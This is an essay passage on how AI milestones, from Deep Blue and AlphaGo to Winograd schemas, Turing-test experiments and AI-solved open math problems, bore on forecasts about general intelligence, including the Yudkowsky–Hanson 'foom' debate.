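Deep Blue scored the position at the end of each line of play by adding up the values of the pieces (one point for a pawn, three for a knight or bishop, and so on) and adjusting the total for features its makers had chosen with the help of grandmasters. Hsu thinks this formula was no better than a middling amateur at evaluating a single position. Deep Blue's strength came from applying the formula to so many positions.

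This design made progress unusually predictable. Researchers found that searching one ply deeper raised a program's rating by 200 to 300 points, a gap at which the stronger player wins about four games in five. In the late 1970s, a program running on a supercomputer won a tournament of players rated between 1,800 and 2,000, while the world champion's level was about 2,900. Closing that gap of about 1,000 points would take between 3.3 and 5 more plies. Since each ply multiplied the work by about six, the hardware had to become roughly 400 to 9,000 times faster. If computing speed doubled every two years, that would take 17 to 26 years, so a program would beat the world champion between the mid-1990s and the early 2000s.

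The calculation is rough, and Hsu notes that some of the later gains came from better scoring and more selective search. But a forecaster could have done the calculation without any opinion about what intelligence is. In 1990 the futurist Ray Kurzweil extrapolated the improvement of chess programs and predicted that a computer would beat the best human players by 2000.

### What people concluded from Deep Blue

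Kasparov himself briefly mistook the machine's calculation for human-like judgment. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he described its pawn sacrifice in the first game of the 1996 match as "a wonderful and extremely human move." He had thought a computer would never give up a pawn without a clear way to win it back, but the machine had calculated far enough ahead to find the moves that would recover it.

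Other observers who knew how Deep Blue worked drew different conclusions. Hofstadter told the reporter in 1996 that he used to think chess required thought and now realized it did not. He said one could bypass deep thinking "the way you can fly without flapping your wings." The computer scientist Drew McDermott used the same comparison to argue the opposite. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), he wrote that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an airplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. He admitted telling his students a year earlier that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players.

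McDermott has a better argument than the critics who called Deep Blue unintelligent because it searched "blindly." He replied that any successful explanation of intelligence will break it down into small steps that are not themselves intelligent, and that single neurons are no more insightful than Deep Blue's processors. He thought Deep Blue lacked intelligence because it was so narrow. It couldn't recognize a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. Davis adds in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that it could not even answer elementary questions about chess, such as what checkmate is or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

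Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought the 1996 match had disproved Hofstadter's prediction but supported the idea behind it. Kasparov had won by stepping outside the game, working out where the machine was weak and steering play in that direction. The 1997 rematch showed that this ability was no longer enough to beat a machine at chess. Davis had allowed for that, and he still held that reasoners that can step back in this way adapt far better than those that can't. He may well be right, but a victory at chess does not test for this ability.

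Hofstadter later thought that Deep Blue had shown chess to be more mechanical than people had realized, as earlier computers had done for arithmetic. This resembles the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, but anyone could inspect Deep Blue and see that it had no general intelligence. In 1996 he still placed music and literature above chess. By 2014 he was telling engineers at Google that he had been badly wrong about chess, and that the rapid improvement of chess programs had first made him doubt that human-level AI was very far away.

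John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, objected instead that researchers had concentrated on winning tournaments. *AI as Sport* (1997) recalls a Russian mathematician's remark that chess was the *Drosophila* of AI, meaning that it could serve the field as the fruit fly had served genetics. McCarthy compared chess research to a genetics that would have produced some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies," because geneticists had spent their time breeding the flies for racing.

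McCarthy identified three techniques that people use in chess and that he thought machines would need for harder problems. People consider only the promising moves, notice when a move resembles one they have already rejected, and divide the board into areas that they can analyze somewhat separately. Early programs used the first two, but programmers dropped them because examining every move with a faster computer won more games. Hsu describes this change as a success, since programs that tried to imitate how people select moves had been stuck at the level of an average tournament player.

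Both accounts are right, and together they explain why the milestone was such weak evidence about general intelligence. Chess had seemed a good test because playing well appeared to require certain abilities, but once winning became the goal, programmers had every reason to find ways to win without them. McCarthy proposed tournaments with strict limits on computation, which would have made this harder.

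### Go as the next test

Hsu recalls that many people responded to Deep Blue by pointing to Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 361 points, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Good (1965), a British mathematician, had predicted in *The Mystery of Go* that Go would be harder to program than chess because its principles are "more qualitative and mysterious." Experienced players often can't explain why one move is better than another. Good thought programmers could either turn Go's principles into precise rules or design a program that learned.

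Two months after Deep Blue's victory, The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (July 1997) explained why the same approach would fail at Go. A chess player has about 35 moves to choose from on average, and a Go player about 200. Looking four moves ahead therefore involves about 1.5 million possibilities in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. Even with pruning, a Go machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to look 14 moves ahead. It would also have no simple way to score the positions it reached, because a single stone can turn a large, secure-looking group into a lost one.

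David Fotland, who had written one of the best Go programs, told the newspaper that brute force was worthless for Go and that a program would have to "play smart like a person." His own program recognized about 1,100 patterns and used some 200 strategic ideas to narrow its choice to five or ten moves. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, said it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat people at the game. According to the article, a computer victory would show AI "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing."

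The article's technical points were sound, but they only ruled out Deep Blue's method. The article still concluded that only something like human intelligence could succeed, overlooking programs that learn, which Good had suggested 32 years earlier. McCarthy made a similar mistake. He wrote that dividing the board into parts was absolutely necessary for Go, and that nobody yet knew how to make computers do it well.

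Hsu thought Go programmers were repeating the error of the early chess researchers. In 2007, when the best programs still lost to good human players, he predicted that a machine could match the world champion within ten years. He planned to use stronger pruning and reuse the results of local fights, on hardware about a million times as fast as Deep Blue. A program did reach that level within ten years, but it used a different method.

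### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

From about 2006, Go programs improved through a method called Monte Carlo tree search. To judge a position, the program plays many quick, partly random games from there to the end and counts how often each side wins, so it doesn't need a formula for scoring positions.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how DeepMind's AlphaGo combined this search with neural networks. A policy network suggested promising moves, and a value network estimated who was winning. The policy network first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. The value network learned from these self-play games. Even without looking ahead, the networks played about as well as the best earlier programs, which simulated thousands of random games.

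AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none in a match that DeepMind announced in January 2016. In March it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one. In May 2017 a newer version beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world (Grace 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*).

The day before the match with Lee began, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage published *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016). He argued that any judgment of the progress in AlphaGo's methods had to account for hardware, data and effort. In DeepMind's tests, the smallest version used 48 CPUs and one GPU and played like an amateur, while the largest used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs and played like a professional. The project also had 15 to 20 people, including experts in computer Go, and part of the program relied on features of the game that the team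 had coded by hand.

Brundage also said in advance which results would make him think the methods were more general. One was success at Go through self-play alone, and another was superhuman play at other games using the same kind of networks. DeepMind achieved both by the end of 2017.

The first came in October 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It had a single network that took a board position and produced a probability *p* for each move and an estimate *v* of the result. Training went as follows:

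1. The network starts with random settings, so its first games are nearly random too.
2. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows a path through possible future moves. At every position *s* on the path, it chooses the move *a* with the highest value of

   Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q is the average estimated result of the simulations that have tried the move, P is the network's probability for it, N(s, a) is how many times the search has tried it, N(s) is the total for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. The first term favors moves that have done well in the simulations. The second favors moves that the network rates as probable and the search has rarely tried.
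3. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates who is winning, and the program uses that estimate to update Q for each move that led there.
4. After the simulations, the program chooses a move according to how often the search tried each one. It records each move's share of the tries as π.
5. When the game ends, the program labels each position with the result *z*, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
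6. The training procedure adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a), plus a small penalty for extreme settings. This brings *v* closer to the actual results and *p* closer to the choices the search made.
7. The program plays more games with the improved network, and the loop repeats.

The loop works because the search usually chooses better moves than the network does alone. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.3, but the search finds that it leads to good positions and uses 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations on it. The training target for that move becomes 0.75. Next time, the network will give the move a higher probability, and the search can use its simulations to look further ahead.

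AlphaGo Zero was superhuman within three days of training. A version that trained for longer won 89 of 100 games against the AlphaGo version that had beaten Ke Jie. But researchers later found ways to beat even very strong Go programs.

In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same loop to chess and shogi as well as Go. It beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, while examining only about a thousandth as many positions per second. Like human experts, AlphaZero relies on learned recognition of positions much more than Deep Blue did, but it still cannot talk about poetry. Hofstadter was therefore wrong about more than brute force, because a machine can also learn to recognize good chess positions without general intelligence. McCarthy's claim that champion-level play was possible with enormously less computation than Deep Blue used has held up better. Kasparov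 notes in an essay on AlphaZero that a chess app on a phone can now be stronger than Deep Blue.

### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero also restarted an argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. In 2008 they had debated whether a single AI system might "foom," meaning improve so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky recalled what he and Hanson had expected. Hanson had doubted that a system's architecture, or basic design, mattered very much compared with accumulated knowledge and specialized components. He expected many companies to supply those components, so no laboratory would get far ahead. Yudkowsky had thought that a better design could matter enormously, as he believed it had when human intelligence surpassed that of other apes. But most of his case had concerned AI systems that improve themselves,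 which AlphaGo Zero did not do in the sense he meant.

Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero's result favored his side. The program was simpler than its predecessor and played better after discarding everything people had learned about Go over centuries. One laboratory had gone far past everyone else in about two years. Yudkowsky agreed that AlphaGo was not a general AI. He also admitted that he would have lost money betting against the speed of its progress, which was more extreme than even he had expected.

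Hanson replied that they had been arguing about systems with abilities as broad as those of the whole economy. Rapid progress in narrow fields was common, he wrote, but progress averaged over all fields had been slow, and at past rates human-level AI might take centuries. He counted AlphaGo Zero as another of computer science's simple, general tools that give superhuman results, like methods for sorting lists and fitting a line to data. He had never claimed that no more such tools would be found, only that simple tools would not be enough, because most real problems need complicated combinations of them.

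They disagreed about whether AlphaGo Zero was less probable if Hanson was right than if he was wrong. Hanson thought it was about equally probable either way, since people find a new tool every so often. Some readers thought he was treating weak evidence as no evidence. One pointed out that earlier game programs had needed complicated, game-specific parts, and that a single learning method had now replaced many of them. That replacement should be somewhat less likely if complexity is unavoidable.

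A commenter defending Hanson's position compared the result to a large terrorist attack. Such an attack is technically evidence that attacks are becoming more frequent, but every day without one was slight evidence of the opposite, and the whole record may show no change. This is a fair warning against updating only on dramatic events, but it does not show that the ratio is 1. Applying it properly would require knowing how often such tools had appeared and how broadly each had worked.

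Another reader asked what would change the minds of people who agreed with Hanson. One such person named two things:

- a fairly confident scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform
- long-run data showing AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex

Hanson called this a reasonable statement of the most relevant evidence. Conversely, a commenter said a rapid takeoff would seem less likely if researchers worked hard on networks that rewrite their own design and saw no large improvement.

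Language models have since gone a long way toward meeting the second of the two conditions. Much larger versions of a fairly simple design could handle a huge range of tasks, which fits Yudkowsky's view of architecture better than Hanson's. But the models got their breadth by learning from an enormous body of human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did without. Anyone who concluded in 2017 that general AI would come from discarding human knowledge would have expected progress from the wrong methods.

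### Who got the dates right

| Forecaster | Forecast | Main basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Chess champion by 1967 | Early programs and the pace of research | 30 years too early |
| Kurzweil, 1990 | Chess champion by 2000 | Trend in program strength | Right |
| Hut, 1997 | Go in 100 years or more | Weakness of existing programs | About 80 years too late |
| Hsu, 2007 | Go champion within 10 years | Faster hardware and better pruning | Right |
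| Hiroshi Yamashita, 2011 | Superhuman Go in 4 years | Trend in program strength | One year too early |
| Rémi Coulom, 2014 | Go in about 10 years | Judgment | About 8 years too late |
| Michael Bowling, 2015 | Superhuman Go within 5 years | Judgment | Right |

Brundage collected the last three forecasts. Coulom had written Crazy Stone, one of the leading Go programs, and Bowling had led the work that essentially solved a form of poker, so both knew the field well. Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought AlphaGo's feat was at least a decade away, but that opinion was common rather than unanimous. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of experts on the question. The table is not a representative sample either, because people remember forecasts that were strikingly right or wrong.

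The two forecasters who extended a measured trend did well, as Brundage would have expected from research on technological forecasting. They needed to know only how strong programs were and how quickly they were improving. The claims that a champion program would need general intelligence were not based on such measurements, and they were wrong for both games.

### Features that allowed a narrow solution

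Chess and Go have the exact rules and unambiguous winners that self-play needs. Deep Blue's search also relied on them, because exact rules let a program work out the consequences of any move without trying it in the world. In both games, players can see the whole board and choose from a limited list of legal moves each turn.

People could have known all of this before the machines won. Shannon chose chess partly because its discrete structure suited digital computers. In 1996 the philosopher John Searle said that chess was mathematically trivial because players have perfect information, unlike in football or war. People who expected a champion program to be generally intelligent focused on how humans play and paid too little attention to what the rules would allow a machine to do instead.

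The technology forecaster Paul Saffo came close to drawing this distinction by accident. In The Spokesman-Review's 1996 story, he asked what the new arbitrary measure should be and suggested either a computer that plays Go or one that can fill in a US tax form without getting an audit. The tax form sounds much less impressive, but a program can't practice on millions of simulated returns unless somebody first builds a reliable model of tax law, messy household records and auditors' behavior. A real return also may not get a clear verdict for years, if ever.

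## Predictions about translation, common sense and conversation

Language lacks the list of legal moves and the final score that let narrow systems win at chess and Go. People who thought a machine would need general intelligence to translate a text, understand a sentence or hold a conversation therefore had a better argument than Hofstadter had about chess. Machines now do all three. The systems that succeeded were mostly language models, which can also do many other things.

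### What "AI-complete" means

The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" in the 1980s, by analogy with NP-complete problems. Roughly, a problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, such as a delivery route that must visit every town on a list and stay under a certain length. It is NP-complete if a computer can also quickly rewrite every other problem in the class as an instance of it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore provide a fast method for every problem in the class.

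People use Montalvo's term to make two different claims. According to *AI-complete*, an entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, solving such a problem presupposes human-level AI, so nobody will solve it until somebody has built AGI. The forum LessWrong defines an AI-complete problem as one whose solution is equivalent to creating AGI, which suggests that anyone who had the solution could turn it into AGI. A task might meet only one of these definitions. Perhaps only an AGI could ever do it, but the solution would be useless for anything else. Or somebody could solve it before AGI exists and then build AGI from the solution.

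Only the claim about turning a solution into AGI follows the analogy with NP-completeness. Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012), tried to make it exact. He imagined a "human oracle," a function that takes in a string of text and returns the answer that the best human mind could give. An AI problem is any problem this oracle can solve. A problem C is AI-complete if it meets two conditions:

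1. C is an AI problem.
2. A computer can convert every other AI problem into C in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

Yampolskiy's first example is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a typed conversation. The judge can pose any problem that people can write down and solve, and the machine has to answer as a person would. A machine that could pass every possible Turing test could therefore solve every such problem. Chess is not an example, because a starting position on a standard board holds too little information to encode, say, a question about foreign policy.

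The proof depends on the words "every possible test." A real judge asks a few dozen questions at most, and a machine might answer those well without being able to answer the rest. *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?* raises another difficulty. Even if a program must understand mathematics to translate advanced mathematics books perfectly, it still only turns a text in one language into the same text in another. Its owners cannot ask it a question or have it prove a theorem without finding a way to put its understanding to other uses, which may be hard. The essay concludes that no narrowly defined problem can be AI-complete.

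### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel, whose warning about easy early successes is the basis for the first-step fallacy, also gave the classic argument that translation needs general knowledge. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) discussed the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story about a boy named John who looks for his toy box and finally finds it. "Pen" can mean a writing instrument or a children's play enclosure, and a translator may need a different word for each. Readers choose the enclosure without hesitation because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are. No translation program had this knowledge, and Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" would choose correctly.

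In 1949 Warren Weaver, an early promoter of machine translation, suggested that a machine could work out what a word meant from enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel answered that context is enough only for an intelligent reader, who brings knowledge of the world to it. He also gave an example of how word association fails. A program that takes "pen" to mean the writing instrument whenever an inkstand is mentioned will be right about "The pen was in the inkstand" and wrong about "The inkstand was in the pen."

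His colleagues usually replied that the machine could be given the facts it needed. Bar-Hillel thought this would require a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical" because people know infinitely many facts. Anyone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. People infer such things instantly, and nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine do so in the same circumstances. He was willing to assume that sentences like the one about the pen were rare, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. But as long as they sometimes occurred, a human editor would have to correct the machine's work. Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that the quality of fully automatic translation, even of scientific texts, "will never approach that of qualified human translators."

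No single event marked the success of machine translation. *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?* points out that specialized programs were already producing serviceable translations of many texts when AGI still seemed remote. Language models now easily handle the toy-box story and much harder passages. They learned to do so by predicting words from the words around them, which is close to what Weaver proposed, but they had a vast body of text to learn from, including a great deal of information about boxes, pens and children. Bar-Hillel was right that a translator needs such knowledge, but he did not foresee that a program could learn it from ordinary writing without anyone compiling the encyclopedia.

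### The trophy and the suitcase

Levesque, the computer scientist who warned about long tails of rare cases, proposed a test of common sense that relies on the same kind of ambiguity. He named it the Winograd Schema Challenge after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), two of whom helped create the challenge, recount its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

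The best-known item is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The question is what is too large, and the answer is the trophy. If the last word is "small" instead, the answer becomes the suitcase. To get both right, a reader apparently has to know that a thing fits inside a container only if it is smaller.

The sentences are paired to defeat shortcuts. Only one word differs between the two, so any rule that ignores that word, such as choosing the noun nearest the pronoun, will give the same answer to both and be right about exactly one. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so such a rule should score about 50 percent. People score around 95 percent.

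Levesque also excluded pairs in which the changed word gives the answer away. In one rejected pair, some women stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic," but pills can't be pregnant. In another, a racecar passed a school bus because it was going so "fast" or so "slow." A program could solve that one just from how often "racecar" and "fast" appear together.

The designers assumed that a system with the knowledge to solve these items would also know much more. Hofstadter, perhaps having learned from chess, warned Davis in a February 2011 email that the challenge would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved the puzzles without any understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, said a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it.

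For several years nobody did. The only formal contest, held in 2016, used 60 similar pronoun problems drawn from existing texts. Six systems entered, and the best scored 58 percent. Most of the others relied on hand-coded knowledge about the examples the organizers had published, and did no better than chance on new ones. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result on the original items to 2018, at 57.1 percent. Kocijan and colleagues reached 72.5 percent in May 2019, and another group had reached 90.1 percent by November. Both groups used language models that they had trained further on problems like those in the test.

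### Shortcuts in the test items

Researchers found that 37 of the 273 items in the standard set had the flaw that Levesque had tried to exclude. In one of them, a tree crashes through the roof of a house in a storm, and the owner has to get "it" repaired or removed. People often write about repairing roofs and rarely about repairing trees, so a program could answer by counting how often the words occur together.

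These items explain only a small part of the result. A program that got all 37 right and guessed at the other 236 would score 155 out of 273 on average, or about 57 percent. The winning model scored 90.1 percent, which is 246 correct answers, so it must have got at least 209 of the other 236 right, or 89 percent.

Less obvious shortcuts may have mattered more. Kocijan and colleagues quote a 2021 paper by Elazar and colleagues, which attributes the apparent progress to lax scoring, leftover cues in the items, and knowledge and reasoning that leaked in from the training data. When Elazar's group corrected for these, existing models' scores dropped significantly. The complaint about training data covers two cases. A model that has seen the test questions and their answers may remember them, which would make its score worthless. But a model that has learned how suitcases work by reading a lot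 about luggage has acquired the knowledge that Levesque wanted to test.

Kocijan and colleagues conclude that solving Winograd schemas does not show that a model has common sense. The test's hundred or so items cover very few areas of common sense, and models that chose the right noun often could not identify the right explanation. Their conclusion about the test still holds, but their low opinion of language models dates from 2022. Models have improved greatly since then, and a current one can easily explain the trophy sentence.

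### Turing's game with modern machines

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test with no fixed set of questions. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing wanted the questions to range over "almost any one of the fields of human endeavor," and guessed that judges might ask about chess, mathematics or poetry. A judge who suspects a prepared answer can change the subject, so the machine's makers can't prepare for everything. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the pass mark people often attach to the test, fooling 30 percent of judges after five minutes, comes from a separate prediction Turing made about machines around the year 2000.

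Levesque wanted to replace the Turing test partly because badly run contests had declared obviously unintelligent chatbots the winners. Jones and Bergen ran the test under controlled conditions for *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), and first reported their results in 2025. Their participants, 126 undergraduates and 158 people from an online research platform, took turns as judge and human witness. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The researchers analyzed 1,023 games and later repeated the test with 205 new participants and games fixed at 15 minutes.

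The researchers gave each language model written instructions. In the minimal version, they told it that it was in a Turing test and gave it background such as recent news. In the persona version, they also told it to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human, where 50 percent means they could not tell the difference.

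| Machine | Instructions | 5-minute games | 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | Persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Minimal | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | None | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 21% | not tested |

The models given a persona passed by this standard, and judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human nearly three times in four. But the score is a poor measure of generality. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and abilities under both sets of instructions, yet its score doubled when it was told to adopt a persona. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, even though it can write programs and summarize legal documents and ELIZA cannot.

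The judges' questions help to explain this. They made small talk in 61 percent of games, and in half they asked about topics such as opinions, emotions and experiences. Only 12 percent of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. A witness's lack of knowledge was one of the most reliable reasons for judging it human. A language model therefore had to hide much of what it knew to win, and Jones and Bergen suggest that the test now measures humanlikeness instead of intelligence.

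Bergen also said, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that the models could appear human but might be less able to work out what that would take. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, left that step to ChatGPT 5.2. They gave it the same description of the experiment that the human participants received, had it write its own instructions, and tested it in Finnish. They expected it to fail, because Finnish makes up little of the training data and everyday speech differs a lot from the written language. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

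This weakens Bergen's point, but 36 games are very few. Segersven and Henttonen had decided in advance that the model would pass if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, a standard that is easier to meet in a small study. With so few games, the result is compatible with Finnish judges being right nearly two-thirds of the time. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, and when they judged by language, they were wrong more often than right. They did better when they probed for known weaknesses of language models. In an earlier test among rock climbers, a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

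None of these experiments comes close to the unlimited test in Yampolskiy's proof. Jones and Bergen propose longer games, expert judges and rewards for correct answers, any of which might give different results. But their study refutes the view that only an AGI could keep up an ordinary conversation for fifteen minutes.

### Did these tasks require breadth?

The claim about order has failed for translation, resolving pronouns with common sense, and short conversations, because machines managed all three without AGI. The clearest case is the version of RoBERTa that scored 90.1 percent on Winograd schemas in 2019. RoBERTa was trained to fill in missing words and could not hold a conversation, so its success showed that the schemas were not AI-complete.

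These predictions differ from the ones about chess, where programs with very little knowledge of anything else beat the attempts to imitate how people think. With language, the specialized programs failed. Hand-coded knowledge did not help the 2016 contestants, and no purpose-built chatbot passed a rigorous Turing test in decades of attempts. Researchers succeeded when they trained models on a huge variety of text, and the same training gave later models many of their other abilities. The people who called these tasks AI-complete were therefore partly right, because the tasks did seem to need broad knowledge, although they did not need a system that could do most of what people do.

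One objection is that this history shows only which method worked first, since a purpose-built system might have succeeded eventually. Specialized translation programs did get a long way, but they learned from translated texts on many subjects, so they too may have absorbed broad knowledge, even though they could use it only to translate. The understanding required also depends on how good the translation has to be. A serviceable translation of a news report is far easier to produce than an excellent translation of a novel, which may require keeping track of allusions, wordplay and what the reader thinks of each character. Translating novels well could therefore require broad understanding even if a narrow program can translate news adequately.

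These milestones were weak evidence about whether the winning system was general, but better evidence about whether its method would extend to other tasks. By 2019, scores on Winograd schemas had risen from near chance to 90 percent in about a year, through a method that nobody had invented for pronouns. That was a better reason to expect success on other tasks than Deep Blue's victory had been. The evidence was somewhat weaker because the developers had partly prepared the models for the test by training them on similar problems. Still, anyone who dismissed the result as a trick would have missed an early sign of what language models could do.

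It is still unsettled whether a solution to any of these three problems could be turned into AGI. Conversation is the best candidate, because people can put almost any request into words, and the same model can then try to answer a question, write a program or prove a theorem. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, rejects the common criticism that passing the Turing test teaches nothing about AI. Yet nobody developed these abilities by starting with a machine that could already pass the test. GPT-4.5 could handle a wide range of tasks before the experiment began, and it then needed only a page of instructions about slang and shyness to pass.

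## Mathematics from the olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

A language model can pass a Turing test by using slang and hiding what it knows, but it needs a valid argument to prove a theorem, so mathematics gives a clearer record of what machines could do at each date. Between July 2024 and November 2026, they moved from olympiad problems, written for gifted teenagers, to the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The systems also changed during this period, and most of the disagreement about these results concerns what kind of system produced them.

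### Silver from specialized systems, gold from language models

Google DeepMind reached the silver standard at the 2024 olympiad with two specialized programs. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. It learned much as AlphaZero did, by searching for proofs of a huge number of practice problems and training on the proofs that Lean accepted. The other program, AlphaGeometry, used fixed rules to deduce everything it could from a diagram, and when these deductions didn't yield a proof, a language model suggested a new point or line to add. Together the programs solved four of the six problems. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and AlphaProof needed up to three days for some of them, while contestants get nine hours for all six.

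In July 2025 OpenAI tested an experimental language model, which it described as general-purpose, on that year's olympiad problems. The model read the problems in ordinary English, kept to the contestants' time limits and wrote its proofs in prose, without Lean or any other tool. It scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind got the same score with a version of Gemini, its general language model, although it had given the model a collection of good solutions and some advice on olympiad problems.

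The gold is stronger evidence of generality than the silver because the systems worked differently. AlphaProof could only prove formal statements, so its success showed that a narrow system could solve hard olympiad problems. The 2025 systems were language models, which did not need the problems translated into formal statements and can attempt tasks far outside mathematics. The scores alone do not show this difference. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) mentions that Harmonic's system, which wrote formal proofs as AlphaProof did, solved the same five problems as the language models.

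Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, thought the gold medals revealed very little about what AI could do. It based this on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five problems that the models solved were rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the one they missed was rated 50. In May 2025 a Gemini model had already solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad. Even a publicly available Gemini model solved the olympiad problem rated 25, given four tries. The gold medals therefore placed the new models somewhere between 25 and 50, which people who followed the field already knew. They did not even show that language models had caught up with AlphaProof, which had solved a problem rated 40 the year before.

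This is a good argument about how much to learn from the July 2025 medal. Someone who had last looked at the field in 2022, when Christiano gave a gold medal a probability of 8 percent, still had a lot to learn, because everyone else had seen the evidence gradually.

Epoch AI credited the models with one advance, in reliability. They could submit only one answer to each problem, and all five proofs were free of logical gaps. The proofs were in prose, so no program could check them. Epoch AI thought this reliability mattered far beyond mathematics, because in many fields people can recognize good work but cannot write a program that does.

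The models also worked differently from people on the easiest problem. A person can solve it by noticing that one of the lines must run along a side of a triangle, which reduces every case to a small one. The models reached the same conclusion through paragraphs of algebra. No publicly available model solved the problem, although Chen had rated it the easiest of the six.

### From set problems to open ones

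Every olympiad problem has a known answer. So does every problem in FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems with computer-checkable answers that Epoch AI launched in July 2025. The best model at the time solved about 5 percent of the problems. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, according to the technology outlet QbitAI.

An AI system that solves an open problem cannot be repeating a solution from its training data unless everyone has overlooked that solution, which can happen. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that AI had solved ten problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Binder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that the literature already contained the solutions, but the problems were so obscure that few people had realized it.

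In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Erdős had made about 80 years earlier. He had conjectured that, among *n* points on a flat surface, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than *n*. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls this the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

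In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns whether the standard equations for a moving fluid always have smooth solutions. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for this and six other problems. Binder estimates that the computation cost $2.7 million. He puts the average for nine other open problems with usable data at $110, so Navier-Stokes cost roughly 24,000 times as much. The solution led to a dispute over credit, because two mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, had been working on a rival proof. They announced a stronger result on November 20.

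### The October release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an internal frontier model, which the public cannot use. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

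*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63 percent of the 372 problems in the release as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6 percent of the problems the model had tried. OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean for 42 percent of the 372. It soon withdrew three papers and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. A typical result took about three hours of the computing that a ChatGPT Pro subscriber can use, which they price very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

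One result showed that no general procedure can decide whether an equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, additions and multiplications has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no such procedure exists for solutions in whole numbers, but they could not extend the result to fractions because nobody had found a suitable way to define the whole numbers within the fractions. The model's 62-page proof did not need such a definition.

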